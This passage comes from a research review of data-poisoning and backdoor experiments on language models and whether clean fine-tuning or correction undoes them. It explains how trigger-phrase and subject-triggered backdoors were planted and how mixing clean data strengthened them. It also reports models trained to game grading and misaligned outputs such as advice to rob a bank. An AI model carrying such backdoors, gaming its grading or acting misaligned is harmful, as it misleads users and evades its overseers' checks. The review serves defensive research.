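The models then went through SFT on helpful and safe conversations, followed by preference training on the same sources. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues reworded the question and checked whether the model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models given the same training, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference.

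The surviving errors could also be very specific. After both stages, a seven-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with a fabricated area for each state as support. Texas is about 1.6 times as large as California.

This was a hard test for the later training because the model had already seen 100 million tokens of false data, or about a million for each comparison if Zhang and colleagues divided them evenly. The later training was also not meant as a repair, and its data probably included little or nothing about the planted comparisons. Still, the result shows that a developer can't count on ordinary chatbot training to remove falsehoods learned in pretraining.

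Another of the four attacks, which planted a trigger phrase meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, mostly did not survive the later training. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, although the phrase still often made them produce incoherent text. This attack may have faded while the false comparisons remained because the safety data dealt directly with harmful requests.

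*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) comes closer to a real repair attempt. It included fake medical articles in the pretraining data, then tried three common remedies on a poisoned model with four billion parameters. One was fine-tuning on MedQuAD, a public set of 16,407 medical questions and answers. The model went through the whole set ten times, in about 2,600 steps. Human reviewers judged its output, and the share of harmful passages had not fallen significantly. The other two remedies, a prompt asking for evidence-based answers and a search that supplied relevant research abstracts, didn't significantly reduce it either.

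MedQuAD covers many medical subjects, so it may have included correct versions of some of the poisoned facts. If so, the fine-tuning data directly corrected some of the false facts, and training on it still had no clear effect.

But a moderate improvement can still produce a non-significant result. The study compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, rather than with a matched control. It also gives two figures for the harmful share of the pretraining data, 0.1% in the description of the fine-tuning and 0.001% in the overview of the remedies, so it is unclear how much false data the model saw. The study notes that results might differ for other models because this one had not learned to follow instructions.

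Checking the model's output did work. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* proposes comparing each medical claim with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and symptoms, and this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check protects the reader but leaves the false facts in the model.

### Backdoors and clean data

The best evidence that training on a lot of clean data can repair a poisoned model comes from backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the study that planted 250 documents in pretraining data, also reports fine-tuning experiments. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, then continued training it on harmless instructions. After about 100,000 of these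 examples, the trigger phrase had almost stopped working, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The same study found a backdoor that lasted longer despite what looks like much more clean training. Near the end of pretraining, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on five batches of text in which a trigger phrase switched the language from English to German. They then finished pretraining on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the last, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

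That clean training lasted only about 1,000 steps, but each step covered 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about a million passages, or two billion tokens. This is ten times the number of clean examples that nearly removed the backdoor from the Llama model. However, the learning rate was at the lowest point of Pythia's schedule, so each step changed the weights relatively little. The models and the backdoors were also different. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of the strength of clean training unless the learning rate and the rest of the training are also the same.

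Examples aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the language-switching backdoor, training on 50 to 100 German questions answered in English greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, which was below 30% after at least 100. The success rate of Pythia's backdoor fell almost to zero after training on 2,000 such examples, whether or not the model had first trained on general instructions.

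*Thought-Transfer* (2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that clean fine-tuning removes such behaviour. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, after altering the reasoning in ten of them but leaving the questions and final answers correct. In one version, the altered reasoning on chemistry problems mentioned an invented textbook. The model then recommended this book in 79% of its answers to questions about where to learn organic chemistry, and never in answers on other subjects. The subject of the question is the trigger, so ordinary users would set off the behaviour without knowing.

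Chaudhari and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean reasoning data for three passes. The attack succeeded on 81 of 100 test questions before this training and 80 after. They conclude that the model had learned the pattern as a concept rather than superficially.

A simpler possible explanation for the result is the small size of the clean dataset. It was only as large as the poisoned one, so it probably had about 1,000 examples.

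| Test | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Compliance after a trigger phrase | About 100,000 examples | Success near zero |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Switch to German after a trigger phrase | About 1 million passages, low learning rate | Weaker, but still present |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Biased answers on one subject | Probably about 1,000 examples, three times each | 81% before, 80% after |

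The reasoning model received about 1% as many different clean examples as the Llama model, so the two results are compatible. Nobody knows how 100,000 examples would have affected the textbook recommendation.

Chaudhari and colleagues also planted a false belief, which is closer to poisoned knowledge. The altered reasoning implied that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, although other ring-shaped molecules also have this kind of chemical stability. The error appeared in 43% of the relevant answers. The researchers suggest that this rate may be lower because the false belief competed with the correct account learned in pretraining. But the test of clean fine-tuning began at a success rate of 81%, so it was almost certainly on the textbook recommendation and doesn't show how long the false belief would have lasted.

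Even the backdoor that faded almost completely is only limited evidence about whether false facts fade, because the training had to weaken the effect of a phrase but did not have to recover a correct answer the model had lost.

### How much more correct data would Russinovich's model need?

Russinovich's model had a fatal-flaw rate of 60.3% after 300 steps of training on correct protocols and 42.4% after 3,000. Any estimate of when it would reach the clean model's 20.4% depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, which two points can't determine.

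One option is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in the number of steps *s* lowers the rate by the same number of percentage points:

*F = 60.3 − 17.9 × log₁₀(s/300)*

Another is a power law, where every tenfold increase multiplies the rate by the same factor, here about 0.70:

*F = 60.3 × (s/300)^−0.153*

The rate could also level off at a floor. If the floor were 30%, a number chosen only for illustration, the curve could be:

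*F = 30 + 30.3 × (s/300)^−0.388*

All three pass through both measured points. The table shows where they go next. These numbers are arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Curve | At 30,000 steps | At 300,000 steps | Reaches 20.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log steps | 24.5% | 6.6% | Near 50,000 steps |
| Power law | 29.8% | 21.0% | Near 360,000 steps |
| Power law with a 30% floor | 35.1% | 32.1% | Never |

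The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it falls below zero at about 700,000 steps. The power law could hold at any dose. A floor is also plausible, because the same training raised the clean model's fatal-flaw rate to 34.1% after 3,000 steps. If the clean model's rate stays above 20.4%, there is no obvious reason for the poisoned model's rate to fall below that.

The measured rates are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 34% to 51%. If we keep the first rate at 60.3%, the straight line reaches 20.4% at about 10,000 steps when the second rate is 34%, and at nearly 6 million when it is 51%. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because both doses used the same 24 questions and their errors should partly move together. Even so, we can't predict a third measurement with much precision from these two.

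Testing a third dose of 30,000 steps would do little to distinguish the three curves, because adjacent curves differ by only about five points at that dose, less than the uncertainty in a single rate from 24 questions. A useful test would need many more questions, more training and more data. Keeping the amount of repetition the same would take about 200,000 protocol examples for 30,000 steps and about 2.4 million for 360,000.

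Early trends can be misleading even with more measurements. In another of their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor using three mixtures of poisoned and clean text. At first, the backdoor worked almost every time with all three mixtures. One version initially faded faster than another, but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training.

Reaching 20.4% would also not show that the correct values had returned. The correct-element share rose from 15.6% to 16.0% between the two doses, a difference well within the noise. Even if that gain were real and continued at 0.4 points per tenfold increase in correct data, it would take 89 more tenfold increases to reach the clean model's 51.6%. The first two doses gave no sign that larger ones would restore the facts.

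### When clean data makes the poison stronger

So far, the correct data has come after the poison. Mixing the two together can have a different effect. Souly and colleagues tested both approaches on the same Llama model. When they scattered the poisoned examples among the clean ones, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference to the backdoor. Training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoning nearly removed the backdoor.

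A plausible reason is that when poisoned examples are mixed throughout training, they keep restoring the backdoor after clean examples have weakened it. This doesn't happen when all the poisoned examples come first, because only clean examples follow.

Mixing can even backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on 600 requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael. Each answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. The training was meant to give the models a 19th-century persona, but at most 10% of their replies to Michael's general questions sounded as if they came from that period.

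Adding clean data turned a weak influence into a working backdoor. Clarke and colleagues then mixed 20,000 clean examples with the same 600 poisoned ones. In the clean examples, users not named Michael asked for a bird and got a bird name still in use. After this training, the persona appeared in 71.9% of one model's replies to Michael and 77.3% of the other's, but it remained rare for other users.

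Every poisoned example contains both a question about birds and the name Michael, so these examples alone don't show which of the two predicts the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples contain questions about birds without old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the only good predictor.

A simple regression model in the study expresses this as a formula. Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share of the planted trait that the model shows is:

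*L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]*

The constant *a* stands for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* for how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, so a model trained only on poisoned data links the trait mainly to the task. It therefore shows little of the trait in ordinary conversation, where that task doesn't come up.

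The paper illustrates the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

These values are close to the results of another of their experiments, in which a model instructed to speak German generated 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael, and a second model trained on the lists. The second model never answered Michael in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training set raised the rate of German answers to 72%. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the reason.

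In the bird experiment, the risk of strengthening the persona came from data similar to the poisoned examples, not from general instruction data. The persona almost never appeared when the training set combined 200 poisoned examples with 4,800 general instructions.

The distinction was less clear-cut in a test of misbehaviour. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its work under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told it to care only about passing. Clarke and colleagues then asked the trained models unrelated questions under the same prompt and counted the misaligned replies, those that showed harmful aims or attitudes.

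| Data mixed with the poisoned examples | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Ordinary answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics | 6.0% |

The untrained model gave misaligned replies 4.3% of the time. Training on general instructions may have slightly strengthened the poison's effect, but the rates come from only three training runs each, and a difference of three points could be partly due to chance.

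None of this shows that fine-tuning an already poisoned model on correct data would strengthen its false facts. In these experiments, the clean examples changed what the model learned during the poisoned training, which is already over when a repair begins. The effect also needs a feature that sets the poisoned examples apart. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the model never answered in German, however much clean data they added.

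The risk matters more to someone assembling a training set. Suppose every false bread recipe in the set comes from one website with an unusual layout. Adding thousands of correct recipes in other layouts might teach the model to give false temperatures mainly when it sees that layout. The model would then do well on ordinary questions about bread, and an evaluation using only such questions would miss the problem.

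Later training on clean data can similarly leave misbehaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data suppressed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when prompts contained cues from the original bad training data.

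## If the model is taught the true fact, is the damage undone?

Correction, or training on the true facts, can restore the right answers to direct questions where replay fails, but it doesn't always undo the damage. In the most detailed test so far, some corrected models could name the right capital of a country but could no longer use it in a simple game that they had played well before the correction.

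### Testing whether a model can use a fact

The usual way to check a poisoned fact is to ask the model about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu also wanted to know what happens when a decision depends on the fact, so they devised a game called Guess the Capital.

The board has eight city cards: a country's true capital, the false capital from the poisoning, and six other cities. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions from memory, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then turns the seven answers into a choice of card, so the choice can change only if the model's answers change.

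Each card has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. The table shows three such patterns for a model that has learned that the capital of France is Berlin.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

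The rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single mistake never changes the result. A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital would produce the second row, and the rule would pick Berlin. If the model instead answers questions 2 and 6 as if the capital were Berlin and the rest as if it were Paris, its answers differ from each of the three patterns on two questions. The rule breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer, and it may pick Rome, which appears in neither the true statement nor the false one.

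Before any repair, the false capitals affected the game much less than they affected direct answers. After training on a thousand false statements per country, the eight models preferred the false capital on nearly every direct test, but the rule picked it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. Game accuracy was 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points lower than after matching training on true statements. The gap was largest for Gemma-2-9B, at 61.7% compared with 88.1%, and extra choices of the false capital accounted for only 10.3 points of it.

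A model can also answer a direct question correctly and still use the false fact when making a decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, the poisoning had nearly eliminated the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it. A correct direct answer after a repair attempt is therefore weak evidence that the poisoning has no remaining effect.

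### Replay left the false capitals in place

Tian and Rizoiu compared replay with correction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They applied each repair to poisoned models and matched controls for 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens.

In one study, the researchers had poisoned the models by adding false statements to the training data while keeping the true ones, and in the other by replacing the true statements with false ones.

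In the study that kept the true statements, replay with 120 geography statements that left out the poisoned countries made the direct answers worse. The model began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121, and the number rose in all three runs. Perhaps practice on similar sentences strengthened the model's habit of completing them the way it had most recently learned.

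Correction worked quickly on the same models. After 512 updates, they preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons, and after 2,048 updates, they preferred it in 163. After the full course of replay, they preferred it in only 14.

Results were similar in two larger models, with one run each. After training on new, unrelated text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and Gemma-2-9B-it in all 12. After correction, both gave the true capital in all 12. Neither model went back to the false capitals after training on another 512,000 tokens of text that didn't mention the poisoned countries, so the correction wasn't just a short-lived effect of recent training.

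This matches what Russinovich found: data with the missing content restored part of the correct-element share, and a falsified version restored none.

### The answer returned, but the game was lost

Correction had a very different effect on the game when false statements had replaced the true ones. In this study, Tian and Rizoiu rotated the capitals of 11 countries, so each country's false capital was the true capital of another. They did this three times, each with a different set of countries and random seed.

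After correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But their average accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction averaged 88.4%.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. Before correction, however, the poisoned models picked the true capital in 81.1% to 93.5% of games, so the decisions were not already broken, as that wording suggests. The models still had the knowledge that the game requires and lost the ability to use it during the correction.

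To separate the effect of correction from that of further training in general, they calculated a contrast for each run:

*contrast = (P_correction − P_replay) − (C_correction − C_replay)*

*P* is the initially poisoned model's game accuracy, *C* is the clean model's, and the label shows which training followed. A negative contrast means that choosing correction over replay lowered the poisoned model's accuracy more than the clean model's. The three contrasts were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points.

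The second value is closer to zero at least partly because replay had also damaged the poisoned model. The reported scores were at most 17.1% for corrected poisoned models and at least 82.9% for corrected clean models. With those scores and a contrast of −27.3, the poisoned model could have scored no more than about 62% after replay, even if the clean model had scored 100%. It had started at 81% or higher, so some of the loss in that run came from further training that contained no corrections.

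The errors don't look like a lingering belief in the false capital. In 696 of 825 games, the corrected model preferred the true capital on all five direct tests and still ended up with the wrong card. It ended up with the false capital in only 25 games. The model answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others, so its answers had almost no relation to the correct ones.

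The corrected poisoned models did even worse on the questions that should have been unaffected. In each game, three of the seven questions, like questions 3, 4 and 7 in the table, have the same right answer whether the model believes in the true capital or the false one. They got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

Nobody knows why this happened. The rotation may have contributed, because training linked each city first to the wrong country and then to the right one. Reversing those links might have corrected the model on one kind of sentence while disrupting the other ways it connects countries with cities. The clean models never had their links reversed. Poisoning the model with cities from outside the set would test this.

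### What happened when the true statements stayed

Game accuracy fell much less when the true statements had stayed in the training data alongside the false ones. It averaged 88.8% before correction and 82.7% after, so most decisions were still right, and the direct answers had also recovered. The contrast between poisoned and clean models ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, with no consistent sign that correction did more harm to the poisoned ones.

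Even here, Tian and Rizoiu found traces of the poisoning. The corrected poisoned models preferred the true capital, but by a much narrower margin than the clean models did, with a median difference in log probability of about 5, compared with 13 to 17. The false capital was also easier to bring back. When instructed to use it, the corrected poisoned models picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected clean models.

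A factual error on the web usually appears among many correct statements, so it would be useful to know whether keeping the true statements protected the models. These two studies can't show whether it did, because they also used different facts and replay data and calculated the scores at different numerical precision. In the study that kept the true statements, three of the six clean models fell below the 80% accuracy that Tian and Rizoiu required for a reliable comparison.

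The Llama and Gemma results have the same problem. When false statements had replaced the true ones in training, correction restored Llama's preference for the true capitals, but all three corrected clean models also finished below 80% in the game. In a separate test that asked for a written choice between A and B, corrected Llama gave no valid replies to 768 prompts, and corrected Gemma chose A on 169 of 192. Models trained only on true statements failed in the same ways, so we can't attribute the failures to poisoning.

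Training on fictional decision tasks didn't help Gemma either. When Tian and Rizoiu combined it with correction, the model answered 47 of 48 factual questions correctly. But it got both the fact and every version of the related decision right in only 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 after correction alone. This was a single run, and its clean control was also failing.

### Correcting the number but not the story

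A capital is a single value, but a false news story makes several claims, and a model can keep one of them after losing another. For example, the Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires inflated the number of people charged over deliberately lit fires from 24 to 183 and also described the charges as arrests for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu asked the model how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. About a quarter of the way through training on the posts, 22 of 48 replies gave the false number, 183. By the end, only three did. A test that searched for 183 would have shown a large improvement, even though the model was still training on the posts.

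But the model had not learned the right number, and it still produced the false story. Of the 22 early replies that gave 183, 15 had changed to 133 by the end, and none of the final replies gave the correct number, 24. Of the 36 written accounts, 15 claimed there had been arson arrests, mostly in response to prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven of those 15 gave the number as 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

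Decisions based on the count got slightly worse as the false number became less common. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100, since the true count of 24 is below both. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. They also rose from 55 to 68 after neutral training, so the increase may be an ordinary effect of training. That effect is less likely to explain why the final level was higher after the false posts.

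To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
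| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording of the training text. The number affected only the figure the model gave, so correcting 183 to 24 in the text would leave the claim about arson arrests almost as common as before. Each row covers only 12 answers from three training runs, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three.

Training a model on true statements doesn't guarantee that it will answer correctly either. Another set of models, which had never seen the false posts and so had nothing to repair, was trained on versions with both errors corrected. These models claimed arson arrests in only 3 of 36 accounts, but gave a wrong number of people charged in 18, about as often as the models trained on the false posts (17). Models trained on neutral text gave a wrong number in only two accounts. The models had evidently learned from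 the corrected posts to report a number, but not which one, so training on corrections can add wrong values if the model doesn't learn the details.

### Why some corrections don't take

Models often fail to learn some of the examples they are fine-tuned on. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* fine-tuned models on ten datasets until training converged, then tested them on the same examples in multiple-choice form. On average, the models failed on 15.3% of the examples.

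The test for failure was strict. The model attempted each question five times, and an example counted as unlearned only if all five answers were wrong. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one right 76% of the time. The 15.3% is therefore probably made up mostly of questions where the model consistently gave the same kind of wrong answer, rather than ones where it was merely unsure.

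One of the five causes the study identifies is a conflict with what the model has already learned. If the original model puts a high probability on a wrong answer, fine-tuning on the right one is slow or unstable. A successfully poisoned model is in this position because it puts a high probability on its false facts, but the study did not use deliberately poisoned models.

Its proposed remedy is to continue pretraining on reliable text about the disputed facts, then repeat the original fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The gains are small, and because the procedure also supplies facts the model never knew, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from resolving conflicts.

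The other causes are missing background knowledge, contradictions within the fine-tuning data, forgetting examples from early in training, and too little training on rare or complex examples. Anyone who collects corrections from the web risks introducing contradictions, because the original falsehood may still be circulating there. To reduce forgetting, the study recommends shuffling the data and repeating examples when accuracy on them drops.

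After the correction, the models got nearly every direct comparison right but still couldn't play Guess the Capital, so incomplete learning doesn't explain that failure.

### What a test of full repair should include

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a set of tests for how deeply a model holds a fact that someone has trained into it. They used the tests on false facts, but the same tests could show whether a corrected model treats the truth like something it has always known. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). Adapted to a model that has been taught the right temperature again, the tests would look like this:

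| What the test covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Use in a task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Consequences | Describe heat safety rules for a bakery kitchen |
| Distant effects | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
| Resistance to challenge | Defend the right temperature against a model that argues for the wrong one |
| Internal representation | Check whether the model's activations mark the true statement as true |

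To implant each false fact, the researchers usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 varied documents that presented it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model then used most of the false facts in related tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument. Longer reasoning didn't help a second model, Qwen3-32B, reject them, so having a poisoned model reason longer is unlikely to be a good substitute for repair.

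Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. If researchers had tested for repair only by asking the model to find errors, it would have passed even though it still used the false law to solve problems.

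The internal test is informative but can't prove that a repair worked. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. After the model was trained on the documents, the standard probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. In a smaller model, they also trained probes specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even if the model represents a statement differently from true ones, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting some other trace of the training.

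Their results also suggest that corrections should be more varied. With the number of documents fixed, greater variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence templates for capitals in their main experiments, and their corrections were probably just as repetitive. This repetition could help explain why correction easily restored the direct answers but did little to improve performance in the game. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same corrections left the clean models' performance in the game largely intact.

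Slocum and colleagues also found that clear, consistent statements of the fact helped, while attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions made no difference. If correction works the same way, varied, plain explanations should work better than repeating one sentence from an authoritative source. No one has yet tested this on a poisoned model.

The challenge needs to last for several turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept any facts listed in a special section of the prompt. The models held to these facts more firmly than a model with ordinary prompting, but gave them up when repeatedly challenged. A corrected model might likewise state the truth at first and return to the falsehood as the challenges continue.

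The test should also include ordinary tasks. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models on 300 false premises from 21 subject areas. Models often corrected a premise presented by itself but went along with it when it appeared in a routine request, even though their internal uncertainty still reflected the error. A corrected model may do the same, for example by leaving a wrong oven temperature unchallenged when asked to format a recipe. Unpoisoned models also do this, so the matched control has to do the same tasks.

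## Is a learned habit of giving bad answers easier to undo than a false fact?

A learned habit of giving bad answers is usually easier to undo than a false fact, at least on ordinary questions. Training on wrong answers can teach a model particular falsehoods and also a general tendency to answer badly, even on questions the training never covered. Training on a few hundred to a few thousand correct examples often removes most of that tendency. Both Russinovich's model and that of Rezaei and colleagues seem to have learned a tendency like this.

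### How wrong answers become a habit

The clearest examples come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

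Researchers usually measure this by asking the model open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér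 and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models.

Steering GPT-4o with one of the ten, a feature for sarcasm and satire, could make it state more falsehoods. Steering changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the model still stores everything it knew. A general tendency can therefore stop a model from giving correct answers without overwriting them.

Training would also plausibly strengthen such a tendency. In a set of 6,000 bad answers, every example reinforces a weight change that makes all of them slightly more likely, while a change that helps with only one answer is reinforced by only that example. The same reasoning suggests why repair can be quick, since every good answer weakens the tendency. A specific false fact is not weakened in this way by correct answers about other things.

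### Repair with correct answers to other questions

Very little correct data can undo a learned habit of giving bad answers. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on correct data for 35 steps of four examples each. (They give the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four would be 140.) Training on secure code left 0.1% of answers misaligned (a single ambiguous case), and training on correct health advice left 0.5%.

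The two repairs differed more on the original task, where the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. Some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels after 180 steps.

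In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Jacob Epifano compared different kinds of correct data. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats. Afterward, 28.5% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. He then trained it for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples: corrected answers to a quarter of the poisoned questions, correct answers to other medical questions, or generic chat.

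The table also shows how well the model answered 200 medical questions that weren't in any of the training data. A judge model scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 100 against a good reference answer. All the quality scores except the original model's are calculated from the differences Epifano reports.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Medical answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 28.5% | about 22 |
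| After generic chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| After correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| After corrected answers to poisoned questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Original, unpoisoned | 0.6% | 85.5 |

Correct answers to other questions helped much more than they should have if the model had simply memorised thousands of separate falsehoods. Fine-tuning on generic chat alone cut the misalignment rate by 13.6 points and restored about 60% of the lost medical quality, although the chat presumably contained little medicine. This suggests that much of the damage was a habit of giving bad advice.

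Part of the improvement after training on generic chat may have come from the model avoiding questions. After that training, 139 to 151 of its 1,120 answers to the open questions contained phrases typical of refusals, compared with 52 to 80 after either kind of medical training. Epifano reports this only as an association, but it resembles how Russinovich's model became vaguer.

Exam results are further evidence that the medical knowledge was still there. Across 17 fine-tuned models, including the fully poisoned ones, accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, stayed within 0.31 points of the original model's. But GPT-4o scored the quality of the poisoned models' written answers at only 36 to 40, compared with 93 for the original's.

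However, the design of this experiment made a habit more likely than a set of memorised facts. Epifano used an adapter of rank 1 on a single layer, so the thin matrices *B* and *A* from the LoRA formula shrink to single vectors, *b* and *a*. For an input *x*, the adapter changes the layer's output by:

*change in output = γ(a · x)b*

The change always points in the direction *b*, and only its size depends on the question. The repair trained the same adapter, so it could simply shrink the change. A larger adapter would have more room to store separate falsehoods.

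The remaining gap in medical quality, 10.5 points after training on corrected answers and 12.8 after training on correct answers to other questions, is also hard to interpret because it could come from lost knowledge, a remnant of the habit or an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. Giving an unpoisoned model the same 107 steps of fine-tuning would help to separate these explanations, but Epifano did not run that control.

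### Does it matter what the correct data are about?

Repair also works when the poisoning is trained into an adapter with more capacity. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made two open models misaligned using rank-32 adapters, which they merged into the weights before attempting repair. Training on 2,000 examples of either correct financial advice or correct medical advice returned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to near its original level of alignment, whichever of three datasets had made it misaligned. The repair was less complete in the other model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct.

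They also tested GPT-4.1, after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences had raised its average score on four misalignment tests from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions each lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08. So did training the model to tell its own summaries from another model's, which teaches no facts about finance or medicine.

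But after training on the summary task, the model's error rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 25%, compared with 12% to 15% after the other three. Training on correct answers may therefore improve truthfulness beyond what a general repair of the model's behaviour achieves.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers from 12 combinations of subject and task, such as financial advice or medical summaries. The resulting misalignment was strongest on questions involving the same task. Training on correct answers from most of the 12 combinations brought it close to zero, regardless of which task had caused it. Perhaps repair depends less on matching the task than the spread of misalignment does because repair returns the model to behaviour it had already learned well.

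Some repairs may seem faster than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a model almost at once, and that the model then stayed aligned through another round of training on bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

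Answer length is unlikely to explain Epifano's results, because the three repair sets contained similar amounts of answer text: about 116,000 tokens of corrected answers, 113,000 of other medical answers and 130,000 of generic chat.

### When the prompt resembles the bad training data

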